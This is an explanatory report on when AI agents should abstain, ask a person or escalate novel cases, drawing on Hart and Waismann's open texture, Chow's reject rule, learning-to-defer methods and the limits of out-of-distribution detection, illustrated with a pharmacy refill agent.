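# Deferring novel cases to human judgment through abstention and escalation

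## What does it mean for a case to fall outside the rules?

An AI system designed to defer to human judgment follows its rules where they give a clear answer. Where they don't, it holds back, asks a person a question, or passes the decision to someone with the authority to make it. The practice is much older than computers. A bank clerk refers an odd loan application to a manager, and a junior doctor rings a senior one at night. Deferral matters for AI because software agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps on someone's behalf, now make decisions that people used to make, and the people who write their rules cannot foresee every situation the agents will meet.

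A specification is the written or formal statement of what a system may, must and must not do, such as a page of company policy, a long public document or a formula. A case is settled if the specification, read in the ordinary way, gives one clear verdict on it, and unsettled if the specification does not cover it or is ambiguous or contradictory about it. In the mid-twentieth century, philosophers of language and law gave reasons to think that writing longer and more careful rules can never eliminate all unsettled cases.

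### Core, edge and the unforeseen

The standard example comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958), who imagined a law against taking vehicles into a park in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*. The law plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether "vehicle" includes bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes, which share some features with cars and lack others. Hart called the plain cases the core of the rule and the doubtful ones its penumbra. Logic alone cannot decide a case in the penumbra, because the deduction would need the premise "this is a vehicle", which is what is in doubt. Somebody has to decide whether the object counts as a vehicle and take responsibility for the consequences.

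Hart was arguing against the American legal realists, who came close to saying that rules settle hardly anything. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains that Hart thought the realists had spent too long with difficult appeals and had mistaken them for the normal business of law. Anyone who studies AI systems through collections of hard cases can make the same mistake. How often an agent meets an unsettled case in its daily work is an empirical question, and researchers cannot answer it with a test set full of dilemmas.

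A careful drafter could have listed the doubtful cases described so far, but could not have listed every doubtful case. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) sets out an argument that the philosopher Friedrich Waismann made in 1945. Waismann imagined looking into the next room and seeing a cat, which later grows to a gigantic size or comes back to life after dying. Neither past use of the word "cat" nor any further fact about the animal decides whether it is still a cat. A word has open texture if such a case is possible for it.

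Waismann held that open texture differs from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but people can fix that by agreeing, say, that a man is tall if he measures at least 1.835 metres. Such agreements can't protect a word against a possibility nobody has thought of. "Mother" had a definite meaning until medicine made it possible for one woman to supply the egg and another to carry the child. Shapiro and Roberts observe that in several of the examples the problem starts when something speakers took for granted turns out to be false. Once such a case arises, people can decide it either way, give the word two senses, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother", though new terms can also have open texture. Many philosophers make an exception for natural kinds such as gold, whose boundaries science may discover. This exception rarely helps rule-writers, whose key words are more often "vehicle", "patient"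 or "harm".

Hart applied the term to legal rules in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his 1961 book *The Concept of Law*, and added an explanation that does not depend on language. Rule-makers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and partly for that reason, their aims are incomplete. The people who banned vehicles from the park decided that quiet mattered more than motorists' convenience. They never weighed quiet against a child's pleasure in an electric toy car because they had not thought of such a toy.

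This second handicap is the important one for AI, because a system that reads the text more closely, or models the authors' minds more accurately, still cannot retrieve a choice the authors never made. It can at best predict what they would choose if asked. Longer rules do not help much. Guidelines for interpretation are themselves general rules in general words, and a drafter who fixes the meaning of "vehicle" in advance is deciding future cases, in Hart's phrase, "in the dark". The problem is worse in some fields than in others. A rule against killing works well because few circumstances outweigh the importance of a life, and its exceptions are few and fairly simple to state, whereas a rule such as "charge a fair rate" leaves nearly every real case open.

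The legal theorist Lon Fuller thought that Hart had conceded too little. Fuller asked about a group of patriots who want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, yet it is far from obvious that the rule should keep it out. On Schauer's reading, Fuller was rejecting the idea that wording alone can fix a rule's core of clear cases, because one has to know what a rule is for before one can tell whether it applies. If Fuller was right, an automated system that looks for unsettled cases by checking the wording will miss cases like the truck, where the wording clearly applies but the result is silly.

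### Three gaps in a formal guarantee

Stating rules mathematically might seem to eliminate borderline cases, since formulas are precise. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a family of designs that would give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. Each design has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, to show that the system meets the specification according to the model.

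In the formal version, a policy π assigns a probability distribution over actions to each history of observations and past actions. The world model *m* takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. Using a set lets the designers represent their own ignorance as well as chance. The specification ψ gives each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, *m*), and the system qualifies if the result falls in a range the designers have declared permissible.

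A novel case can defeat this arrangement in the world model, in the specification or in the verifier.

A case can fall outside the rules because the system's world model doesn't represent it. A warehouse robot's model, for example, may have states for people who stand or walk but none for a person lying on the floor. A proof about the robot would still be mathematically valid, but it wouldn't apply to that person. Dalrymple and colleagues expect such gaps, partly because powerful AI will itself create unprecedented situations. They calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification over *n* steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a thousand steps, that lower bound is about 37 per cent. They propose monitoring the running system for signs that the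 model no longer fits and, when these appear, handing control to a simpler backup system that can reach a safe state. For a self-driving car, they suggest a full rulebook inside the scenarios that the model describes and a smaller core of safety rules outside them.

The specification can fail even if the model is perfect. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is a vague predicate, with edge cases on which people disagree. In their formalism, the specification ψ must always return a number and cannot return "no verdict", so whoever writes it has to assign values to the disputed cases as well as the clear ones. They sketch a definition in which an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default level and an alternative event would have led to a better one. Someone has to supply the default for each context, so a context that nobody anticipated has none. The design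 does allow several specifications, or a probability distribution over them, which is an improvement because a system could treat disagreement among them as a reason to consult a person. However, it would catch only the disagreements that the candidate specifications contain.

Finally, the verifier may not reach a result in time. The formal definition permits an algorithm that never terminates and keeps producing better estimates. Suppose that values of 0.999 and above are permissible and that, when the system must act, the verifier has only narrowed the value to between 0.98 and 0.9995. The system can't yet tell whether the value is permissible, even though the question has an answer. More computing time may resolve this kind of uncertainty, and better data may correct a world model, but neither can define "harm" if people haven't yet decided what it means. The case for asking a person is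 strongest when such a decision is missing.

### Unfamiliar inputs and unsettled rules

The warehouse robot's problem and the problem with "harm" are easy to confuse because both can be called "novel". An input is unfamiliar if it is unlike the situations that the system's makers trained or tested it on. The rules may or may not settle what to do in such a situation. In this report, a "novel case" is one that is unfamiliar, unsettled by the rules, or both.

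An invented example shows the difference between the two. A pharmacy chain runs an agent that handles requests for repeat prescriptions under three written rules. The agent must approve a refill if the patient's record shows a valid prescription with refills left and a last supply that runs out within a week. It must refuse any other request. It must never leave a patient without a drug on a short list of those that are dangerous to stop suddenly. The specification does not rank the last two rules.

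| | The rules settle the case | The rules do not settle the case |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | A regular customer with two refills left asks for blood-pressure tablets that run out on Friday. The agent must approve. | A customer on a listed anti-seizure drug has three weeks' supply left, flies abroad tomorrow for six weeks and wants the refill now. Such requests come every summer. One rule requires refusal; another forbids leaving the customer without the drug. |
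| **Unfamiliar input** | A customer asks for a drug that came on the market last week. The agent has never met its name, but the record is in order and the tablets run out tomorrow. The agent must approve. | A flood evacuee from another region asks for the same anti-seizure drug. The clinic that prescribed it is under water, and the agent can find no record of the evacuee. |

Researchers have devised many scores for how strange an input looks. An agent that defers whenever an input looks strange will ask a pharmacist about the new drug, even though the rules are clear. It may also decide the traveller's request without noticing that the rules conflict.

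Published specifications contain conflicts as ordinary as the traveller's. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) divided a version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, into 405 rules and confirmed five contradictions. In one, a user asks the model to add explanatory comments to code that contains a syntax error, and to return only the code. One principle prohibits changes the user did not request, while another requires code meant for use to run. The researchers counted a pair of rules only if both had equal authority, a concrete situation triggered both, and no response could satisfy both even after allowing for the document's examples and exceptions. The five are therefore strict contradictions that one method found. The count excludes ambiguities, as well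 as situations the document does not address, where there are no two rules to compare.

The evacuee's case is harder than the traveller's because the agent lacks both facts and a decision from the company. The refusal rule rests on the assumption that anyone with a prescription has a record within reach. The flood has made that assumption false, much as medicine did with an assumption behind the word "mother". The rule about dangerous interruptions protects patients who take a listed drug, and the missing record would have shown that the evacuee is one. The agent doesn't know which drug the evacuee takes, at what dose or since when, though an old label or a call to another pharmacy might supply those facts. But nobody at the company has ever weighed how much evidence the pharmacy should demand from someone who has lost the means of providing any, when a missed dose may bring on a seizure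 and a wrong one may do harm too.

### Four responses

Hart argued in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* that every legal system compromises between two needs. People need rules they can apply to themselves without consulting an official, and they need some issues left open until an informed official can see the actual case. An AI agent whose rules may not cover a case is like a private person who may need to consult an official, and it has four options.

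The agent can abstain, which means withholding an answer or action. In this case, it tells the evacuee that it cannot process the request. Abstention is often less neutral than it looks, and here it has the same immediate effect as a refusal.

The agent can ask a person a specific question and continue once it has the answer. For example, it might ask the pharmacist on duty whether a legible label on an empty bottle will do in place of a record, then finish the job itself. This takes the pharmacist a minute, but the agent has to work out which question matters, because a correct answer to the wrong question won't help much.

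The agent can escalate, which means passing the decision itself to a person with the authority to make it. The pharmacist then gets the whole case and decides whether to supply the drug and how much. This takes more of the pharmacist's time but depends less on the agent's understanding of the problem. Deferral is the general term for asking or escalating, and the reviewer is the person who receives the question or the case.

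Or the agent can act on its best reading of what the rules are for. It might give the evacuee three days' supply and make a note in the file. (A small supply could also serve as a fallback, the action that a system takes by default while no human answer is available.) Developers are giving models more room to do this. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) asks models to use good judgment in situations that their instructions do not explicitly address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, however, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts, found them similar in philosophy and in practice, and complained that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to guide a model through a difficult case.

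Law has long used the fourth course. Under the standard of reasonable care, as Hart describes it, individuals weigh the risks to others against the burden of precautions for themselves, and a court may later tell them they got it wrong. This avoids the delay of asking first. But it relies on a court hearing about the mistake and on somebody being able to make good the losses, which is difficult when a patient has already swallowed the wrong drug.

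## When is a question to a human worth its cost?

An agent that sent every refill request to a pharmacist would make few mistakes of its own, but it would save the pharmacy no work. If it never asked, it would save the pharmacist's time, but the pharmacist couldn't prevent any of its mistakes. Engineers first worked out how to choose a point between these extremes for machines that read printed characters.

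### Chow's rule

Print wears and smudges, so a reading machine sometimes can't distinguish between two possible letters. It can give its best guess or reject the mark and leave it for someone else. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) treated this choice as a problem in statistical decision theory, which assigns a loss to each outcome and picks the option with the lowest expected loss. In 1970, Chow gave a general account of the tradeoff between errors and rejections.

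The derivation is short. Let an error cost 1, a correct answer nothing and a rejection *c*. Write *p*(*y* | *x*) for the probability that the right answer is *y* when the machine sees *x*. If the machine answers, it should name the most probable *y*, and it will then be wrong with probability 1 − max *p*(*y* | *x*). Because an error costs 1, that is also the expected cost of answering. Rejecting costs *c* whatever the truth is. So the machine should withhold its answer when

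1 − max *p*(*y* | *x*) > *c*.

This rule picks the option with the lower loss in every case, so no other rule can have a lower average loss. Only the ratio of the two losses matters, so if an error has a loss of 100 and a rejection has a loss of 5, *c* is 0.05.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) argues that a system can follow Chow's rule without estimating probabilities exactly, as long as it correctly determines whether they are above the threshold. In the paper's example, there are two possible answers and *c* is 0.2. The system should answer when either has a probability above 0.8, and it makes no difference whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

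Errors often differ in severity. A day's delay with blood-pressure tablets is less serious than the wrong dose of an anti-seizure drug. The same argument then applies to expected loss, which weights each possible error by its severity. The system should withhold its answer if the best one available has a greater expected loss than withholding does.

### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage and selective risk describe how a system with such a rule performs. Coverage is the share of cases the system decides itself, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. Suppose the pharmacy agent receives 1,000 requests, and its chance of error is 1 per cent on 700 of them, 10 per cent on 200 and 40 per cent on the other 100.

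| Threshold *c* | Requests the agent decides | Coverage | Expected errors | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 100% | 67 | 6.7% |
| 0.2 | 900 | 90% | 27 | 3% |
| 0.05 | 700 | 70% | 7 | 1% |

With a lower threshold for abstaining, a system answers fewer requests but more accurately, and it must withhold more answers to prevent each additional error. Withholding answers to the 100 hardest requests prevents 40 errors, whereas withholding answers to the next 200 prevents only 20 more.

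A company may find it hard to set *c*, since it would have to weigh harm to patients against minutes of staff time. It could instead cap the selective risk and maximize coverage, or fix the coverage to suit its staff and minimize selective risk. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that all three approaches lead to the same kind of rule. The system compares each case's expected loss with a threshold, and may have to choose at random only when the two are equal.

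However, because selective risk is an average, a cap on it can let through a few dangerous decisions when most of the work is routine. If the company sets the cap at 2 per cent, the agent can decide all 700 easy requests and about 88 of the middling ones, picked at random. Each of those 88 has a 10 per cent chance of going wrong, five times the cap. Where statistical guarantees on selective risk are available, they usually have the same weakness.

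### When the reviewer makes mistakes too

Chow's constant *c* sets the same penalty for every rejected case, no matter who handles it or how hard it is. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced "learning to defer", in which a model either predicts or passes the case to a decision-maker, who may have extra information but can also be wrong or biased. They replaced *c* with the decision-maker's loss on the case, and proved that the two formulations are equivalent when that loss is constant.

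Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that screens for melanoma and does badly on a rare type without pigment. Under Chow's rule, the model would pass such cases to a doctor. But they point out that if the doctor is even worse at spotting this type, it may be better for the model to predict despite its uncertainty.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020) show in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that, if all errors are equally bad and asking has no cost, the system should defer exactly when its best answer is no more likely to be right than the expert's. They also allow for a cost each time the system asks, so in general it should ask when its own expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the cost of asking.

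Apply this to the refill agent. Say that a wrong action costs 100, whoever decides on it, and a question to the pharmacist costs 5. (The second figure would rise if other cases were waiting for the same pharmacist.) Let *p* be the agent's chance of error and *h* the pharmacist's. The agent should ask when

100*p* > 100*h* + 5, or *p* > *h* + 0.05.

If the pharmacist errs 2 per cent of the time, the agent should ask whenever its own chance of error is above 7 per cent. If the pharmacist errs 20 per cent of the time on strange cases, the agent should ask about those cases only when its own chance of error is above 25 per cent.

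Suppose the agent has a 22 per cent chance of getting the request wrong for the flood evacuee, who has no record within reach. Acting then has an expected cost of 22. Asking a pharmacist who is right 98 per cent of the time costs 7, so the agent should ask. But if the evacuee's situation confuses the pharmacist as well, and the pharmacist's error rate *h* is 20 per cent, asking costs 25 and the agent should decide for itself. Novelty strengthens the case for deferring only if it raises the agent's error rate more than the reviewer's, so an agent should consider both rates before deferring a case because it looks strange.

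Reviewers' accuracy on strange cases has to be measured, but there are reasons to expect them to keep an advantage on some. A pharmacist can examine the evacuee or ring a colleague who knows the clinic. The formula also depends on there being a correct answer. If the company has never decided how much evidence to require, a pharmacist with authority is partly setting the answer, and it's hard to say what a 20 per cent error rate would mean. One could compare the pharmacist's decisions with what the company would decide after careful thought, but the formula would still leave out any value in having an accountable person make the choice.

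In practice developers have to learn both error rates from data. Mozannar and Sontag show that training a simple model first, estimating its confidence and the expert's separately, and letting the more confident one decide can fail. In their example an expert classifies the larger of two groups perfectly. A model limited to a single straight line through all the data serves neither group well, but one trained together with the deferral rule can defer the larger group to the expert and specialise in the smaller. Their method trains the two together by treating "defer" as one more label that the model can output. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes extensions to several experts, and notes that these early training objectives can miss an error-free division of labour even when the family of models contains one. All these methods learn from records of past decisions, which don't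 exist for a kind of case that has never come up.

### Choosing the question

The calculation so far applies to escalation. A specific question helps only if some answer would change what the agent does. Decision theorists call the expected improvement from asking the value of information. To compute it, the agent finds the best action it could take after each possible answer, averages the values of those actions weighted by the probability of each answer, and subtracts the value of acting now.

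Suppose the agent assigns a 70 per cent probability to the evacuee taking the weaker tablet and 30 per cent to the stronger one. Supplying the weaker tablet now has an expected loss of 30. Asking someone to read the label on the empty bottle would settle the matter with a loss of 5, saving 25. Asking when the evacuee last saw a doctor might also be informative, but the question is worth nothing if the weaker tablet would remain the best choice whatever the answer.

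Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built a language-model agent on this principle. One of their tests mixed an animal-guessing game worth 1 point with a medical diagnosis worth 10. A fixed confidence threshold would require the same certainty for both. Across four kinds of task and several penalties for asking a question, their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. However, it relied on the language model's own probabilities and simulated replies, and it looked only one question ahead, which undervalues questions whose benefit comes after a follow-up. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses the same comparison and offers one way to set the penalty for a question. In one test, messages carried no penalty up to a word limit, and the penalty then rose steadily until the message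 was twice that length.

### Actions that nobody can undo

The simplest way to allow for irreversible mistakes is to raise the cost of an error, *L*. The refill agent should ask when *p* > *h* + 5/*L*, so setting *L* at 1,000 lowers the two thresholds from 7 and 25 per cent to 2.5 and 20.5 per cent. As *L* rises, the term for the cost of asking, 5/*L*, shrinks towards zero, but the pharmacist's error rate, *h*, stays the same. High stakes can therefore justify asking when the pharmacist is only slightly less likely to be wrong than the agent, but not when the pharmacist is more likely to be wrong.

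Some developers want models to be more cautious than an expected-cost calculation would make them. *SIGMA* (2026) reproduces a model specification that tells a model to accept a worse expected outcome in exchange for less variance when harm may be irreversible, on the grounds that missed opportunities usually come up again. This advice is sensible for an agent about to delete a database, but it helps less with the evacuee, because a seizure after a missed dose may also be irreversible, and holding back is then no safer than acting.

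*Metis AI* (2026) argues that systems built to maximise expected utility are biased towards committing too early, because they neglect the options that an irreversible step destroys. This is a fair objection to a calculation that treats each choice as the last one, but not to expected utility in general, since a calculation over several steps can account for the value of the lost options.

Developers who can't estimate that cost can sort actions by how reversible they are. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes five classes, R0 to R4, and a default gate under which the system asks a person before any action in the top three. The gate doesn't require a probability of error, but an action counts as reversible only if the backups and recovery commands work, so developers need accurate information about both. The paper presents the classes as an addition to judgments of severity and confidence.

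### Asking now or later

An agent on a long task can also keep working and ask later. Suppose that the refill agent has a 10 per cent chance of error on a request and the pharmacist has a 2 per cent chance. Acting immediately has an expected cost of 10 and asking has an expected cost of 7, so asking is better than acting, but searching a regional database first, at a cost of 1, is better than either. The search has an 80 per cent chance of cutting the agent's chance of error to 1 per cent and a 20 per cent chance of raising it to 46 per cent, so the average is still 10 per cent. But the agent can now act in the good case, at an expected cost of 1, and ask in the bad case, at a cost of 7. The total expected cost, including the search, is 1 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 7 = 3.2, less than half the cost of asking immediately.

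Mathematicians call this an optimal-stopping problem. At each step the agent compares the cost of stopping now with the expected cost of taking one more step and then choosing again. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) applied the idea to a small language model that can hand its task to a stronger model partway through an answer. The same arithmetic applies when the helper is a person. At the last step, when no more evidence can arrive, the small model should hand over if its chance of success is below *q* − *γ*/*L*, where *q* is the helper's chance of success, *γ* the cost of handing over and *L* the cost of an error. With *L* at 100, *γ* at 5 and *q* at 0.98 or 0.80, the agent should hand over if its chance of success is below 93 or 75 per cent. These correspond to the refill agent's thresholds of a 7 or 25 per cent chance of error.

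The threshold for handing over can be very different at earlier steps. In a simulation of 40 cheap steps, Shaikh found that the small model should at first hand over only if its chance of success was below 2 per cent. This threshold rose gradually to 8 per cent, then jumped to 75 per cent at the final step. A short-sighted rule that compared handing over now with finishing alone handed over 68 per cent of tasks, compared with 40 per cent under the optimal policy, and was both costlier and less accurate. When steps are expensive, the pattern can reverse, and early hand-overs become worthwhile.

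Shaikh's test on real models used 257 programming tasks and one constant threshold, so the changing schedule has not been tested on real data. The small model handed 37 per cent of the tasks to a stronger model, and accuracy rose from 62.3 to 74.7 per cent for about the same amount of computing. The theory assumes that the helper is equally reliable on every task, but the stronger model failed 19 per cent of all the tasks and 44 per cent of those the small model had failed. Setting the threshold from the overall figure would have greatly overestimated the stronger model's reliability on the hard tasks.

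Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, studied a more general fallback, which could be a human expert, a stronger model or a plain refusal. They gave the fallback a fixed reward and stopped the model's reasoning once its chance of reaching a correct answer dropped below that reward. A small network estimated this chance from the model's internal activations. On competition mathematics, one model that normally solved 43 per cent of the problems finished only a tenth of them under this rule, and got 91 per cent of those right. The rest went unanswered, so the result shows that the rule selects problems well, but not how well a model and a human expert would do together. They also proved that, if the estimates are exact, the rule never does worse than always answering, though it can still stop a line of reasoning that would have reached a correct answer.

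Waiting to ask can make the answer less useful when the agent commits to things in the meantime. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* by removing a piece of information from a task's instructions and supplying it at different points in the work. They reasoned that an answer can help only with work that doesn't already depend on a guess about the missing information. On a benchmark of short tool-using tasks, agents that never learned a missing goal succeeded at least once in three attempts 40 per cent of the time. Learning the goal 10 per cent of the way through raised this to 78 per cent, but learning it at 30 per cent raised it only to 50 per cent, and by 70 per cent it no longer helped. A missing data source mattered less at the start, and supplying it still helped somewhat until about halfway. Some of these groups contained only a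 handful of cases, so the exact figures are less certain than the finding that the benefit of learning a missing goal drops early.

An agent should therefore gather evidence freely while it is only reading, as in the database search, and ask before it acts on a guess about what the person wants.

### A probability worth trusting

Every calculation above starts from the system's chance of error. As *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes, Chow assumed complete knowledge of the relevant probabilities, which people seldom have in real problems. Shaikh proves that if the threshold is set where the two options cost the same, the extra expected cost of a bad estimate is at most the cost of an error times the average gap between the estimated and true chances of success. The worst cases occur when a model is confident but wrong. When Shaikh made 30 per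 cent of the simulated failures look like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2 to 85.7 per cent, yet the model handed over fewer tasks, 37 per cent instead of 47.

To withhold the least certain tenth of cases, a system only needs estimates of the chance of error that rank the cases correctly, as Davidov and colleagues show. A rule such as "ask above a 7 per cent chance of error" requires the estimates themselves to be accurate.

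Language models can learn to judge better which problems they can solve. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) found that small open models tended to overestimate their abilities. The researchers used reinforcement learning to reward a model for correctly choosing between solving a problem and delegating it to a stronger system. One model's score, which weighs both kinds of choice equally and has a maximum of 1, rose from 0.51 to 0.80 on mathematics and from 0.42 to 0.64 on science. The training depended on problems with known answers, and the model attempted each one five times.

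A pharmacy could do something similar with its routine refills, where an estimate of 5 per cent is sound if about one in twenty such requests has gone wrong in the past. For the evacuee, the pharmacy has no similar requests to count, and no agreed answer on how much evidence to demand against which it could check the agent. If the agent puts its chance of error at 5 per cent when the true figure is 40, it will act at an expected cost of 40 when asking a reliable pharmacist would have cost 7.

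## Can a system recognise a situation unlike those it was built for?

A system's estimate of its own chance of error is least reliable for cases without precedent. Engineers have therefore looked for a separate warning that goes off when an input does not resemble the training data. They call this out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. A distribution is a source of inputs, such as one hospital's scanner, and an input is out of distribution if it comes from a different source than the training data. The warning covers only unfamiliar inputs, so a familiar request on which the rules conflict would not set it off. Much of the research tests image classifiers, which give each picture one of a fixed set of labels.

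### From a picture to an alarm

Take a classifier that sorts pictures into airplanes, cats and trucks. Its second-to-last layer produces a list of numbers, called features, that summarise the picture. The last layer turns the features into one number per label, called a logit, and a higher logit means more support for that label. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. If *f*ₖ(*x*) is the logit for label *k*, the probability of that label is

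*p*(*k* | *x*) = exp(*f*ₖ(*x*)) / Σⱼ exp(*f*ⱼ(*x*)).

An OOD detector reduces the logits or the features to a single score. In the formulas below, a higher score means a more familiar input.

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability of the model's favourite label:

*s*(*x*) = maxₖ *p*(*k* | *x*).

A clear photograph of a cat might produce logits of 1, 5 and 0 for airplane, cat and truck, giving a score of 0.98. A blurred shape with logits of 1, 1.5 and 0.5 would score 0.51. The method assumes that strange pictures will also produce low scores.

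The energy score uses the same logits but adds them up:

*s*(*x*) = log Σₖ exp(*f*ₖ(*x*)).

The energy itself is the negative of this number, so familiar inputs have low energy. The cat scores 5.0 and the blur 2.2. Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, so logits of 11, 15 and 10 would also give a maximum probability of 0.98. The energy score would rise from 5 to 15, because it also depends on the overall level of the logits.

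Mahalanobis distance works on the features. Before deployment, an engineer runs the training pictures through the model and records the average features μ꜀ for each label *c*, together with a matrix Σ that describes how the features usually spread around those averages. A new picture with features *e*(*x*) then gets the score

*s*(*x*) = −min꜀ (*e*(*x*) − μ꜀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*e*(*x*) − μ꜀).

A picture's Mahalanobis score is minus the squared distance from its features to the nearest label's average, scaled by how much those features usually vary. If the features vary independently, a gap of 4 units in one feature adds 16 to the squared distance when training pictures typically vary by 1 unit in that feature, but only 1 when they typically vary by 4.

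The detector raises an alarm when the score falls below a threshold. Engineers can set the threshold using familiar pictures that they kept out of training, for example at a level that 95 per cent of them exceed. That fixes the false-alarm rate at about 5 per cent, but the share of unfamiliar pictures that the detector catches depends on which ones it receives.

To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers plot the share of unfamiliar inputs caught against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area under this curve, the AUROC, equals the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen unfamiliar input as less familiar than a randomly chosen familiar one. Suppose three familiar pictures score 5, 4 and 2 for familiarity, and two unfamiliar ones score 3 and 1. The unfamiliar picture has the lower score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or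 0.83. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

### What the scores measure

None of these formulas includes information about where an input came from. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better formulas of the same kind cannot fix this flaw. Distance scores measure whether the model represents an input in an unusual way, and logit scores measure whether it is undecided among its labels. Either can be a poor guide to whether the input comes from a new source, because a classifier learns only what helps it tell its own labels apart.

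Li and colleagues trained a small image network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A person would easily see that a dog is none of the three, but nothing in the training had rewarded learning features that distinguish dogs from cats, and the network's features for the two animals overlapped heavily. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from images of the three training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

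Li and colleagues estimated how well any formula could separate familiar from unfamiliar pictures using a network's features. They used four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with a thousand labels, and three sets of pictures from elsewhere. For each combination of network and picture set, they trained an "oracle", a simple classifier that learned from the features of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures. Real detectors don't have that advantage, because their designers don't know what will turn up. Even so, the oracle could not cleanly separate the two groups on the harder sets. The researchers treat its remaining error as irreducible for any method that uses those features. That claim is a little too strong, because the oracle could only draw a straight boundary and a curved one might do better. The oracle's performance is still a generous estimate of what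 a detector could achieve without having seen any unfamiliar pictures.

Real detectors fell well short of the oracle, mostly because distance formulas count every feature, including unhelpful ones. When Li and colleagues limited Mahalanobis distance to the directions that best separated a particular set of unfamiliar pictures, its AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the useful directions differed between sets. For one network, using the 32 best directions for one set improved detection of that set and worsened it for the other two. A designer would therefore need to know which kinds of unfamiliar input to expect before choosing features to detect them.

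Scores based on logits can flag familiar inputs as novel and can also miss novel ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is right and the model is uncertain even though the photographs are familiar. Li and colleagues tested whether the scores could separate these photographs from pictures of objects outside ImageNet's thousand labels, and the AUROC was only about 0.6. The networks were also as confident on pictures of striped surfaces, which fit none of the labels, as on ordinary photographs, and every logit score tested performed close to chance on the striped pictures.

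### Larger models, ensembles and practice with outliers

A larger model trained on more varied data learns more features, and some of those will happen to distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Li and colleagues confirm that this helps, but slowly. The largest network in their comparison was trained on internet-scale image data, and its oracle still had an error above 5 per cent on the hard set of objects outside ImageNet's labels. The best practical score did worse than the oracle at every model size, because the designer still didn't know which features to use.

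Another approach trains several models and treats disagreement among them as a sign of novelty, on the reasoning that they agree where they have plenty of data and diverge elsewhere. But the models disagree about labels, and that disagreement shrinks as the training set grows. With unlimited pictures of airplanes, dogs and trucks, all the models would learn the same boundaries between those three, so they would also agree on how to label a picture of a boat. In a small experiment with a statistical approximation to such a group of models, Li and colleagues found that detection of unfamiliar pictures got worse as they added familiar data. A company that kept collecting routine cases could therefore make its system worse at detecting novel ones.

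In outlier exposure, developers add pictures from an unrelated collection during training and reward the model for spreading its probability evenly over the labels when it sees them. In Li and colleagues' test, this improved detection on most sets of new objects, but not on handwritten digits, which look quite unlike the added photographs. It also reduced the model's accuracy on altered pictures of familiar objects by more than 10 per cent, apparently because the model had learned to be unsure too often.

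Developers can also add a label for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The network correctly gave bottles and cans the "anything else" label, since they resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

One might instead ignore labels, model how common each kind of input is in the training data, and flag the rare ones. A simplified version of an example from Li and colleagues shows the problem. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar ones from a bell curve centred on 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. Among familiar inputs, −2 is rarer than 1.5, so a detector based on rarity flags −2 first. Yet −2 is about 400 times more likely to come from the familiar source than from the unfamiliar one,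 while 1.5 is almost three times more likely to come from the unfamiliar source. The detector needs the ratio of the two probabilities, which requires some description of the unfamiliar source, and nobody has that for a truly unforeseen case.

### Does deferral need to know where an input came from?

Defenders of confidence scores can argue that a system doesn't need to recognise whether a situation is new. Under Chow's rule and its successors, a system should defer to a person when it is likely to be wrong, wherever the input comes from. If a classifier reads scans from a new hospital correctly, flagging them as unfamiliar only wastes a doctor's time. Deferring may also be right for a familiar photograph, if it shows two objects and the model can't determine which one the user means.

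This reply accounts for some of the evidence against the scores. Li and colleagues tested a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When they set the threshold to accept 95 per cent of familiar sentence pairs, over 95 per cent of pairs from a different collection, SNLI, also passed. The scores therefore failed completely as a test of where a pair came from. But SNLI poses the same task with sentences from other sources, so high confidence may have been justified for many of its pairs. Li and colleagues note that users often want a model to cope with modest changes in its inputs rather than flag them.

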